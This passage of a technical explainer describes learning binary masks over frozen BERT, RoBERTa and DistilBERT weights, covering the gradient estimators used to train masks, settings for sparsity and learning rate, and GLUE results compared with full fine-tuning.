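# Learning binary masks over frozen pretrained transformer weights: what masking can and cannot change compared with fine-tuning

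## What does it mean to train a mask instead of the weights?

Mask training adapts a pretrained neural network to a new task by learning which weights to keep and which to replace with zero. The weights are the numbers, often many millions of them, by which the network multiplies its inputs. They get useful values during pretraining, a long first stage of training on general data such as books and encyclopedias. Engineers usually adapt the network to a particular task by continuing to train the weights on examples of that task. Mask training instead freezes the pretrained values and learns only a yes-or-no choice for each weight.

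Setting some weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged can teach new tasks to BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit and Wang, 2020) reports that, with about 1.3% of its weights set to zero, BERT could judge whether two news sentences mean the same thing about as well as a fine-tuned copy, whose weights had all been trained further. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) got results comparable to fine-tuning on eleven language tasks in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*. They called this surprising because masking can only select weights, while fine-tuning can change all of them.

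### The models, the head and the tasks

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a stack of transformer blocks that have the same design and process a text one after another. Both masking papers used the smaller version, BERT-base, which has 12 blocks and about 110 million weights. It represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of 768 numbers, and every block revises those vectors.

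A block does this with six weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each turn a token's vector into a new one. The block compares each token's query with every other token's key to calculate how much the first token should draw on the second, then averages the value vectors in those proportions. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where softmax converts a row of raw scores into positive shares that add up to one and d is the length of the vectors. A fourth matrix, W_AO, recombines the result. In the feed-forward part, W_I widens each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, a fixed nonlinear function transforms it, and W_O brings it back to 768.

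Masks usually cover these six matrices, which hold about 7.1 million weights per block, or 85 million across BERT-base. Most of the other weights are in the embedding layer, the table that gives each token its starting vector. Zhao and colleagues did not mask this table because they reasoned that it stores general word meanings which every task needs. They also left the biases and layer-normalisation parameters unmasked, a small set of terms that shift and rescale the vectors, because masking them brought no benefit.

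The experiments also use two models related to BERT. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated BERT's pretraining with more carefully chosen settings and data, and found that the same design could perform much better than the original had. RoBERTa-base also has 12 blocks. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a six-block network to imitate BERT. DistilBERT is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, and keeps 97% of its measured language ability.

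None of these models produces a task label by itself. Getting one requires a task head, a small matrix that turns the model's final vector for a sentence into one score per label. The head has a row of 768 numbers for each possible label, so a two-label task needs 1,536. Full fine-tuning, the standard method, updates the head and every weight beneath it, so each task has its own complete copy of the model.

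LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the best-known way to avoid those copies. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adds the product BA of two thin trained matrices, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 768 by 768 and the shared inner dimension of B and A is 4, training adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. LoRA can change every entry of W₀, but the changes together must form a low-rank matrix. A mask acts on each entry separately, but it can only keep the entry or set it to zero.

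Most of the comparisons use tasks from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine English sentence-understanding tasks. Six of them recur in the masking literature.

| Task | What it asks | Training examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does the first sentence imply the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | Accuracy |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to this question? | 105,000 | Accuracy |
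| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | Accuracy |
| CoLA | Is this string of words a grammatical English sentence? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| RTE | Does the first sentence imply the second, yes or no? | 2,500 | Accuracy |

Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the true cases it finds.

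About 68% of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a classifier that answers "yes" to every pair has an F1 of about 81. When Radiya-Dixit and Wang trained only the head on top of an unmodified BERT, it answered "yes" to every pair and scored 81.2, while full fine-tuning averaged 89.4. Any improvement a masked BERT makes over the head-only score must therefore come from the mask.

### The masked layer

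An ordinary layer takes an input vector x and computes y = Wx. A masked layer computes

y = (W ⊙ M)x

where M is a matrix of the same shape as W containing only zeros and ones, and ⊙ means elementwise multiplication: each weight meets the single mask entry in its own position. Take a layer with four weights.

```
      W                  M               W ⊙ M
( 0.8   -0.5 )       ( 1   0 )       ( 0.8    0  )
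( 0.3    1.2 )       ( 1   1 )       ( 0.3   1.2 )
```

For the input (1, 2), the outputs without the mask are 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and 0.3 + 2.4 = 2.7. With the mask, they are 0.8 and 2.7. The first output changes sign because the mask removes the only negative term in its sum. One of the mask's four entries is zero, so its sparsity is 25%, and the three remaining weights form the subnetwork. A binary mask can only keep a weight or set it to zero, so no mask could change the 0.3 to 0.4.

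A model with N weights has 2ᴺ possible masks, which is too many to try for the 85 million weights in BERT's blocks. Training instead gives each weight a real-valued score and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used, a weight is kept if its score reaches a fixed threshold and set to zero otherwise. The scores can be discarded after training, so each task keeps only its own mask M, and all tasks share the same weights W.

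Radiya-Dixit and Wang trained the head's weights as usual. Zhao and colleagues gave the head random weights and learned a mask over them too, so training changed none of the weights in their models.

### From image networks to BERT

The method comes from computer vision, where Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) used it in *Piggyback* to make one image network serve many tasks. An earlier system, PackNet, pruned the network after each task and retrained the freed weights for the next, but performance fell on later tasks because fewer free weights remained. *Piggyback* instead froze VGG-16, which was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and learned a mask for each task. On recognising car models, the error rate was 54.7% when only a new head was trained, 11.9% with a mask, and 12.5% for a separately fine-tuned network. The approach also worked well on paintings and sketches. Since no task changes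 the shared weights, learning a new task cannot worsen performance on earlier ones.

A year later, a second line of work applied masks to networks that had not been pretrained. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) found that a good mask alone could make a network useful even when its weights kept their random initial values. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an untrained network is right about 10% of the time. A mask that kept the weights that had grown large in a separate training run raised this to nearly 40%. Training the mask itself raised accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a trained mask reached 65.4% and trained weights reached 75.4%. Zhou and colleagues called such masks supermasks, and Radiya-Dixit and Wang later used the term for masks on pretrained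 BERT.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. They kept 30% of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50, a large image network, and reached 73.3% accuracy. That equals the accuracy of a fully trained ResNet-34, which has about as many weights as the subnetwork. But the match depends on starting with a network more than three times the size of ResNet-34, and ordinary training of the same Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. The result also depends on how the random weights are chosen. The 73.3% came from weights that all had the same magnitude within a layer and differed only in sign. With weights from a normal distribution, the best subnetwork reached 68.0%.

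The two BERT papers appeared in April 2020 and had different motivations. Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid storing a full model for every task. Radiya-Dixit and Wang had noticed that fine-tuning a model with 109 million parameters took between 234 and 36,816 update steps, depending on the task, and left the weights very close to where they started. They reasoned that if such a small adjustment is enough, a heavily restricted one might be enough too. But this closeness doesn't explain well why masking works, because most of the masked versions of BERT that performed well were quite far from the pretrained weights, measured by total absolute change.

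Masking BERT successfully depended on pretraining. When Radiya-Dixit and Wang shuffled BERT's weights, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and then trained a mask, MRPC performance fell from 91.3 to 81.2, no better than always answering "yes". The success of masking random image networks therefore does not carry over to a transformer of BERT's size. *The Curious Case of Developmental BERTology* (Wang, 2020) left open whether it would carry over to a much larger one.

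### Other things that go by the name of masking

Mask training and masked language modelling, BERT's pretraining task, share the word "mask" only by coincidence. In masked language modelling, Devlin and colleagues pick 15% of the tokens at random, replace most of them with a placeholder, and train the weights to recover the originals. Mask training leaves the text complete and the weights fixed, and learns which weights to remove.

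Pruning for compression also sets weights to zero, but its purpose is to shrink a network that already performs its task without making it perform worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018) note in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruning can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without harming accuracy. Wang distinguishes the two by their objectives, since compression preserves performance on the old objective while transfer learning moves the model to a new one. The choice of weights supports this distinction. Pruning commonly deletes the smallest weights, on the assumption that they matter least. The weights that Radiya-Dixit and Wang's MRPC mask removed had an average magnitude of 0.038, more than a hundred times the average for the same number of the smallest weights. A mask that deletes only 1.3% of a model would also do little to compress it.

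Lottery tickets are closer to mask training, and the supermask work grew out of them. Frankle and Carbin train a randomly initialized network, delete the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. They then train this sparse network, called a "winning ticket", which can match the full network's accuracy at 10–20% of its size or less. In that last stage the mask stays fixed and the remaining weights are trained, which is the reverse of mask training. Wang describes the two as complementary, since a winning ticket's structure makes good weights easy to find, while a pretrained BERT's weights make a good structure easy to find.

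Sparse fine-tuning is the easiest method to mistake for mask training because the formulas use the same symbols. In sparse fine-tuning, the mask marks which weights training may update, and the layer becomes W + M ⊙ Δ, where Δ holds the learned changes. A zero in M leaves a weight at its pretrained value, whereas in mask training it removes the weight. Suppose the mask for the small matrix above had a single 1, in the position of the −0.5. Sparse fine-tuning would keep the other three weights and could change the −0.5 to, say, −0.1. Mask training would keep the −0.5 and set the other three weights to zero.

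*Super-Tuning* (Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik, 2026) applies sparse fine-tuning to Llama language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Its method, Super, is unrelated to supermasks despite the name. It borrows a score from pruning, based on the size of a weight and the strength of the inputs that reach it, and uses it once to choose a fixed set of weights to train. Training the lowest-scoring weights often worked well. A pruning method would delete these weights first, and Ilin and colleagues suggest that training can change them more freely because the model's existing computation depends on them least.

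## How can gradient descent learn a yes-or-no choice for each weight?

Gradient descent trains a network by reducing its loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. For every trainable number, it calculates a gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Each training step then moves every number a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate scales the move.

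Gradient descent can't directly train a mask entry that jumps between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer keeps a weight when its score is at least 0.01, and the score is now 0.02. Raising the score to 0.021 doesn't change the mask or the loss, so the gradient is zero. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), which trains masks over the neurons of a frozen network, explains that the derivative of a step function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. With the true gradient, the scores would never move, so researchers either keep the hard choice and substitute an approximate gradient, or make the choice gradual during training so that a real gradient exists.

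### A threshold with a substitute gradient

Zhao and colleagues start each weight's score s at a random value from a uniform distribution and use one threshold τ for the whole model. The mask entry m is then:

m = 1 if s ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

By the chain rule, the gradient of the score is ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂s, where L is the loss. The first factor is how the loss would respond if the mask entry could vary smoothly, and standard training software computes it. The second factor is the derivative of the threshold, which is zero. The straight-through estimator replaces that zero with 1. The update is then

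s ← s − η · ∂L/∂m

where η is the learning rate. The network still computes its answers with the hard 0 or 1. Only the gradient calculation treats the threshold as if it passed the score through unchanged.

In this example of one training step, an output has two weights, 0.8 and −0.5. Both inputs are 1 and the target is 1. The threshold is 0.01, the learning rate is 0.02, and the loss is half the squared error. Both scores start above the threshold, so the mask keeps both weights. The output is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the error is −0.7 and the loss is 0.245.

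| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weight | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Score before the step | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Gradient (error × weight × input) | −0.56 | 0.35 |
| Score after the step | 0.02 + 0.0112 = 0.0312 | 0.015 − 0.007 = 0.008 |
| New mask entry | 1 | 0 |

The second score has dropped below the threshold, which switches its weight off. The output becomes 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.02. Training still updates the second score, however. At the next step the error is −0.2, so the mask entry has a gradient of 0.1 and the score falls further, to 0.006. A batch with errors of the opposite sign would raise the score and could switch the weight back on.

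In the table, the error times the input is the gradient that ordinary training would use to change the weight itself. The score's gradient is that gradient multiplied by the frozen weight, as Mallya and colleagues derived for their image networks. A score therefore falls when fine-tuning would have pushed the weight towards zero, and rises when fine-tuning would have pushed it away. In the example, fine-tuning would have raised both weights, moving −0.5 towards zero and 0.8 away from it.

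Each score's gradient is proportional to the size of its weight. With the same error and input, the score for a weight of 0.001 moves 800 times less than the score for a weight of 0.8, so plain gradient descent barely changes the scores of tiny weights. Whole layers can lag because typical weight sizes differ from layer to layer. Mallya and colleagues considered starting the scores in proportion to the weights, or dividing each layer's gradients by its average weight size. Starting all scores at the same value and training them with Adam worked best, by about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

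Adam, the usual optimiser for BERT, largely removes this handicap for small weights. It keeps a running average of each number's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second (Kingma and Ba, 2014). Multiplying all of a number's gradients by a positive constant therefore leaves its steps unchanged, and a negative constant only reverses them. Each score's gradients are multiplied by its frozen weight, so under Adam only the weight's sign affects how the score moves. The score of a weight of 0.001 can then reach the threshold as fast as any other, even though removing that weight hardly changes the output. Some of the zeros in a trained mask may therefore have little to do with the task.

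### How wrong the substitute gradient can be

Based on the gradient of 0.35 in the example, we would expect changing the second mask entry from 1 to 0 to lower the loss by 0.35. The change actually lowered it by 0.225, because the gradient is the slope at 1, and the slope changes between 1 and 0.

The same error can reverse the direction of a step. If the target is 0.6 instead of 1, the loss is 0.045 with both weights on and 0.02 with the second one off, so the second weight should stay off. But once it is off, the output of 0.8 is too high, and the gradient of the second mask entry is 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1. Gradient descent then raises the score until the weight comes back on and the loss goes up. The score then falls again and keeps crossing the threshold.

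*Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) describes the same kind of oscillation slowing training in networks that round their weights to a few allowed values. The paper calls the estimator "Empirically Good but Theoretically Questionable". *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) accepts that the gradient is biased, meaning wrong on average, but argues that training only needs a direction that usually lowers the loss. Its evidence comes from simulations of random events rather than from masks. For masks, the best support is that the method has worked in practice, training useful masks on both image networks and BERT.

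### Drawing the mask at random

Radiya-Dixit and Wang turned the score into a probability instead. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, and a random draw then decides whether to keep the weight:

m = 1 with probability p = σ(s), and 0 otherwise

A weight is kept 50% of the time when its score is 0, 99.3% when it is 5, and 0.7% when it is −5.

Each draw still turns the weight fully on or off, but the average loss over many draws changes smoothly with the score, so it has a true gradient. If the other mask entries stay fixed, this gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the loss with the weight on and the loss with it off. Measuring that difference for each of BERT's 85 million maskable weights would take far too many runs of the model. The REINFORCE method can estimate the gradient from the draws alone, but its estimates vary so much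 that training becomes slow and unstable.

Radiya-Dixit and Wang used a straight-through gradient here as well. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) writes out the formula for a sigmoid gate:

∂L/∂s ≈ ∂L/∂m · p(1 − p)

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "straight-through" is used for two different methods. One, used by Zhao and colleagues, simply replaces a threshold's derivative with 1. The other is an estimator for random on-off units, which approximates a gradient that actually exists.

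In the two-weight example, with the target back at 1 and the first weight kept on, switching the second weight off lowers the loss by 0.225. The straight-through gradient approximates this difference as 0.35 when the draw keeps the second weight and 0.10 when it removes it. These values average exactly 0.225 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.993 (a score of 5) they average 0.348, which is more than 50% too large. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) traces the bias to the step that treats random sampling as if it were the identity. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) states more precisely that, on average, the estimator gives the correct gradient for a straight-line approximation of the loss. The error can therefore be larger when the loss curves more between off and on.

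The draws also add noise, since the same score can get a gradient based on 0.35 at one step and 0.10 at the next. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 0 but about 0.007 at a score of 5, so plain gradient descent would move the score of 5 almost 40 times more slowly, though Adam cancels most of this difference.

Randomness remains after training because the scores define probabilities rather than one fixed mask. Radiya-Dixit and Wang evaluated each trained model with ten draws of the mask, and the results had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on MRPC and 1.0 on RTE. Even without training, scores of 5 would set about 0.7% of the weights to zero by chance, which is about half of the 1.3% of zeros in their MRPC mask.

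### Softening the choice with the hard concrete distribution

In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) replaced the random draw of 0 or 1 with one that can also give values in between. They designed it for training a network's weights and mask together. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) applied it to BERT with frozen weights to test which linguistic properties the model encodes.

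Each mask value z comes from a score s and a random number u between 0 and 1:

c = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + s) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2c − 0.1))

The first line produces a number between 0 and 1. The constant β, called the temperature, controls how close that number tends to be to 0 or 1. The second line stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so the result is often exactly 0 or 1. For example, with a score of 0 and a temperature of 0.5, u = 0.1 gives z = 0, u = 0.6 gives z = 0.73 and u = 0.9 gives z = 1. At these settings, about 23% of draws are exactly 0 and another 23% are exactly 1.

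For a given u, z changes smoothly with the score wherever no clipping occurs, so training can use a real gradient. The probability that z is not exactly zero also has a formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(s − β log(0.1/1.1))

Cao and colleagues average this probability over all mask entries, multiply it by a constant λ, and add the result to the loss. Keeping a weight therefore adds to the loss, so if the weight does not help with the task, its score falls until the weight is usually off. Neither of the two earlier methods pushes mask entries towards zero in this way. The penalty depends only on how many weights the mask is likely to keep, so it does not favour removing large weights over small ones.

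The value of λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and performance. Cao and colleagues left it at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half, and then held it constant. In tests with one mask entry per neuron, raising its final value from 1 to 125 cut the F1 score for recognising names from 87.9 to 50.7. Accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell less, from 93.4 to 84.9.

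When a draw is clipped to 0 or 1, the task loss gives that score no gradient, which happens in about 98% of draws at a score of 5 and a temperature of 0.5. Louizos and colleagues did not expect this to be a problem, because many networks already use functions that are flat over part of their range. Cao and colleagues made only one draw per training step, which reduces computation but leaves the gradient noisy.

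Training also optimises a soft mask, although the goal is a binary one. After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the random number and set each mask value to z = min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(s) − 0.1)). This is exactly 0 only for scores below about −2.4 and exactly 1 only for scores above about 2.4. Any score in between shrinks its weight, so making the mask strictly binary requires rounding, which can change the model's answers.

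Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, prefer a similar soft mask, without the clipping, for finding subnetworks in image models. They argue that straight-through gradients are biased and leave many weights stagnant, so the search may never consider them. The arithmetic above shows the bias, but the stagnation is less clear for thresholded scores, since a weight that is off still has a gradient. For the weight to stay off, its score would have to keep moving without ever reaching the threshold.

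Their experiments do not show which way of training masks works better for BERT. Their method reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of a small image network's weights left, while Gem-Miner, an earlier mask search with straight-through gradients, reached 77.9%. But the two methods also differ in what they optimise, and both results come from subnetworks whose weights were trained afterwards. The successful BERT masks also remove far fewer weights. Zhao and colleagues, Radiya-Dixit and Wang, and Cao and colleagues each used one way of training masks and did not compare it with the others.

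### Keeping a fixed share of the weights

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, use a ranking in place of a fixed threshold:

m = 1 if s is among the top K% of scores, and 0 otherwise

They applied this to Llama and Qwen language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which they had already fully fine-tuned. In most experiments they masked four consecutive layers and removed 10% of the weights in those layers. When computing the gradient, they treated the ranking as the identity function, as in the straight-through estimator.

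A ranking controls sparsity exactly, which a fixed threshold does not. It also introduces a new inaccuracy, because the gradient is computed as if each score could change alone, even though another weight must leave the top K% whenever one enters.

The share of weights to remove must also be chosen before training, and a poor choice forces the mask to remove useful weights or keep harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues tried removing between 2% and 40%. Removing 10% worked well for some of the coding tests, but a smaller share was better for following instructions. They also chose which layers to mask by trial, using a tenth of the training data, and the best group of layers differed between models and tasks.

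In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) see the need to choose what share of the weights to keep as the main weakness of the ranking method. If each layer can have its own share, even a network with three layers and 950 weights has over 18 million possible combinations. They give each layer as many dummy scores as it has weights, and training keeps the top half of the combined list. Because the dummy scores correspond to no weights, the number of real weights kept can range from none to all of them.

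They tested this on small networks with random weights, using FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs. The ranking method with a fixed share reached 77.7% accuracy with 90% of the weights removed. Double-scoring reached 82.7%, but removed only 81% of the weights. In the run where it removed 90%, its accuracy was 78.0%, practically the same as with the fixed share. At that sparsity, the benefit is therefore not having to choose a share for each layer. They did not test whether this benefit carries over to pretrained transformers.

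### How many weights to switch off at the start

With thresholded or sampled masks, the number of zeros in the initial mask matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues fixed the threshold and shifted the range of the random starting scores to produce initial masks with 1% to 95% zeros. They ran each setting four times on MRPC, RTE, CoLA and SST-2, with all 12 of BERT's blocks masked.

Starting the mask with 3–10% zeros generally worked. At 95%, performance was poor on all four tasks because the starting mask removed most of what BERT had learned in pretraining. Performance was also worse at 1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a mask that starts by keeping nearly all the weights is harder to adapt to the task. The starting percentage mattered less on the larger SST-2 dataset than on the small RTE dataset.

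The result at 1% does not hold in general. Radiya-Dixit and Wang trained good masks from scores that all started at 5, which keeps almost every weight. Mallya and colleagues started with every weight on, and found that randomly starting with half of them off worked less well. The learning rate may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues ran the sparsity test at a fixed rate of 0.00005. When they later tuned the rate, the best values for the same four tasks were 10 to 20 times higher. At the lower rate, few scores may have crossed the threshold, which would make it hard for a mask that began with too few zeros to add more.

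The initial mask also affects the final one. Radiya-Dixit and Wang gave a chosen fraction of the smallest weights an initial score of −5 and all the others 5. By varying that fraction, they produced trained masks with between 1% and 89% zeros. Training made nearly full initial masks sparser and very sparse ones fuller.

Without a penalty or a fixed share, the amount of drift depends partly on how long training lasts. Both masks started with no planned zeros, but the MRPC mask ended with 1.3% zeros after 345 steps and the MNLI mask with 12.9% after 36,816 steps. Radiya-Dixit and Wang describe MNLI as a more complicated task, which may well require more changes. But MNLI training also ran for over 100 times as many steps, giving the scores more time to move, so the final sparsity is a poor measure of how many weights need to be removed for a task.

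### Which layers to mask

Zhao and colleagues also tested masking only some of BERT's blocks. The table gives their average results when the masks started with 5% zeros. In each cell, the first value is for masking the blocks nearest the output, and the second is for masking the same number of blocks nearest the input. Scores are accuracy for MRPC and RTE, and Matthews correlation multiplied by 100 for CoLA.

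| Blocks masked | MRPC: upper / lower | RTE: upper / lower | CoLA: upper / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.8 / 79.1 | 67.5 / 60.6 | 53.8 / 53.5 |
| 6 | 86.2 / 81.4 | 69.6 / 63.2 | 55.1 / 56.5 |
| 8 | 86.1 / 82.9 | 70.5 / 64.9 | 58.3 / 57.4 |
| 10 | 86.8 / 85.9 | 69.5 / 68.3 | 59.5 / 58.9 |

Masking upper blocks was better in every case except CoLA with six blocks, where the difference was well within the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that lower blocks capture general features of language that most tasks can use unchanged. Performance on CoLA improved steadily as they masked more of the upper blocks, while performance on MRPC and RTE changed little beyond six. CoLA involves judging whether a sentence is acceptable, which takes both grammar and meaning, and BERT represents these at different depths.

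Masking fewer blocks also made the starting sparsity less important. With all 12 blocks masked, starting at 15% zeros instead of 5% lowered MRPC accuracy from 86.2 to 82.5. With only the top four masked, the same change raised accuracy from 84.8 to 85.1. For their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues left BERT's two lowest blocks unmasked and started the other ten at 5% zeros.

Masks that cover the whole model do not necessarily leave the lower blocks intact. Radiya-Dixit and Wang found more zeros in the lower blocks than in the upper ones, and more in the query, key and W_I matrices than in the value, W_AO and W_O matrices. A high count of zeros means that many scores crossed the threshold, but it doesn't measure how much removing each weight helped.

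Zhao and colleagues did not mask the embedding table, which holds about 21% of BERT's parameters, so each task's mask is smaller. They also left the biases unchanged. Mallya and colleagues did the same because earlier work had found little benefit in training biases for each task.

### How far a score can travel

Learning a mask usually requires a much higher learning rate than fine-tuning. Radiya-Dixit and Wang used 0.2 for the scores, 10,000 times the 0.00002 they used for weights, and lower rates for the scores failed on MRPC.

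Adam's limit on step size helps explain why. Kingma and Ba show that each step changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate, however large its gradient is. MRPC training had 345 steps, so any score could move by at most about 345 times the learning rate. The table assumes that a score starts at 5 and falls by the maximum amount at every step.

| Learning rate | Farthest move | Lowest score reachable | Chance of keeping the weight there | MRPC F1 |
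|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69 | −64 | About 0% | 91.3 |
| 0.02 | 6.9 | −1.9 | 13% | 82.0 |
| 0.002 | 0.69 | 4.31 | 98.7% | 0 |
| 0.0002 | 0.069 | 4.93 | 99.3% | 0 |
| 0.00002 | 0.0069 | 4.99 | 99.3% | 0 |

At 0.2, a score can reach 0, where the weight is as likely to be off as on, after only 25 steps in the same direction. At 0.02 this takes 250 of the 345 steps, and few scores will move so consistently because gradients differ from batch to batch. The F1 at 0.02 is 82.0, barely above the head-only F1 of 81.2. At 0.002 and below, no weight could become more likely to be off than on, so the mask could hardly learn anything.

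The limited range does not fully explain the F1 of 0 in the table, which means that the model never correctly identified a paraphrase. A mask that stayed almost unchanged should have been able to do about as well as the head alone. Radiya-Dixit and Wang do not explain why the masked model did worse.

The learning rate has to suit the distance a score must move. Mallya and colleagues started their scores at 0.01 with a threshold of 0.005. Their learning rate was only 0.0001, but a score could cross the threshold in about 50 steps. Cao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.2 for their hard concrete scores and 0.00005 for the head. Zhao and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each task, and most of their best values for masks were about 10 to 50 times those for fine-tuning.

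Zhang and colleagues trained their masks at learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00002, at which Radiya-Dixit and Wang's method failed. In a ranking, a score only has to overtake another score, rather than reach a fixed value. When two scores are close together near the cut-off, a very small change is enough to swap which weight the mask keeps.

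## Does a mask do as well as full fine-tuning on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT?

On BERT and DistilBERT, a well-tuned mask scores about as well as full fine-tuning on most tasks. On RoBERTa, it scores slightly lower on ten tasks and nine points lower on an eleventh. Most of the evidence comes from the two April 2020 papers, which disagree about BERT. Zhao and colleagues found almost no loss from masking BERT, while Radiya-Dixit and Wang's masks scored clearly below fine-tuning on five of eight tasks.

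### Eleven tasks and three models

Zhao and colleagues used five GLUE tasks (RTE, MRPC, CoLA, SST-2 and QNLI) and six others. In three of the others, the model classifies tweets as positive or negative (SEM), questions into six types (TREC), and news stories into four topics (AG News). In the remaining three, it labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech (part-of-speech tagging, or POS), marks names (named-entity recognition, or NER), and picks the most plausible continuation of a text from several sentences (SWAG).

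They trained each model on each task with both methods, using four random seeds. Training ran for up to ten passes through the data, with early stopping based on the development set, which was kept out of training. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Fine-tuning could change every weight, while masking could only choose which weights to keep, even in the head, where the weights were random.

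The table gives the average development score for fine-tuning and then for masking, with the smallest training sets at the top. Scores are Matthews correlation multiplied by 100 for CoLA, F1 for NER, and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | BERT: fine-tuned / masked | RoBERTa: fine-tuned / masked | DistilBERT: fine-tuned / masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.2 / 69.5 | 78.2 / 69.2 | 62.2 / 61.6 |
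| MRPC | 86.1 / 86.8 | 89.8 / 88.5 | 85.4 / 86.0 |
| SEM | 86.6 / 85.9 | 90.2 / 90.1 | 85.9 / 86.6 |
| TREC | 96.4 / 96.0 | 96.2 / 95.9 | 95.7 / 95.9 |
| CoLA | 59.6 / 59.5 | 62.1 / 60.3 | 55.1 / 53.1 |
| NER | 94.6 / 94.5 | 94.9 / 93.9 | 94.1 / 94.1 |
| POS | 97.7 / 97.7 | 98.1 / 98.0 | 97.6 / 97.6 |
| SST-2 | 93.3 / 93.2 | 95.0 / 94.5 | 91.6 / 91.3 |
| AG News | 94.4 / 94.2 | 94.7 / 94.5 | 94.2 / 94.2 |
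| QNLI | 91.0 / 91.3 | 92.9 / 92.4 | 89.0 / 89.2 |
| SWAG | 80.9 / 80.3 | 83.4 / 82.1 | 72.5 / 71.0 |

On BERT, masking and full fine-tuning never differ by more than 0.7 points, and masking scores 0.1 points lower on average. The average gap is similar on DistilBERT, at 0.2 points, but masking scores 2.0 points lower on CoLA and 1.5 lower on SWAG.

On RoBERTa, by contrast, masking scores lower than fine-tuning on all eleven tasks. The average gap is 1.5 points, or 0.7 without RTE. Most of the gaps are small enough to dismiss individually, but if the two methods were equally good and each task were a coin toss, masking would score lower on all eleven only about once in 2,000 tries.

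Masking lowered RoBERTa's RTE score by 9.0 points, which is too much to blame on the choice of seeds, since the standard deviation between seeds is 1.1 for fine-tuning and 2.1 for masking. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the dataset's small size may have contributed. That can't be the whole explanation, because masking didn't lower BERT's score on RTE, and it lowered RoBERTa's by only 1.3 points on MRPC, which has about 1,000 more training examples. The masked RoBERTa scored 69.2, the same as a fine-tuned BERT, so on this task masking removed the whole advantage of RoBERTa's better pretraining.

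RoBERTa's nine-point gap on RTE could reflect a poor choice of settings as much as a limit of masking. Zhao and colleagues experimented on BERT to choose which blocks to mask and how many weights to switch off at the start. They then used the same settings for RoBERTa without repeating the search, and acknowledged that these were surely not the best for every model and task. Across the settings they tried on BERT, its average RTE accuracy ranged from 56.7 to 70.5.

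Development scores are somewhat inflated if researchers use them to choose a method's settings. Zhao and colleagues also report results on separate test sets for five of the tasks. Masked and fine-tuned BERT had identical error rates on POS (2.34%) and NER (9.85%) and nearly identical ones on AG News (5.62% and 5.66%). Masking was slightly worse on SEM (12.03% against 11.87%) and better on TREC (3.30% against 3.80%), although the TREC difference is only two or three of the 500 test questions. The largest difference for any model was on NER with RoBERTa, where masking had an error rate of 11.03% and fine-tuning 10.43%.

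These test results are the clearest evidence that masking matches fine-tuning, but they come from tasks where the development scores were already close. RTE, CoLA and SWAG, where masking did worst on RoBERTa or DistilBERT, have only development scores.

### Eight tasks with a freely trained head

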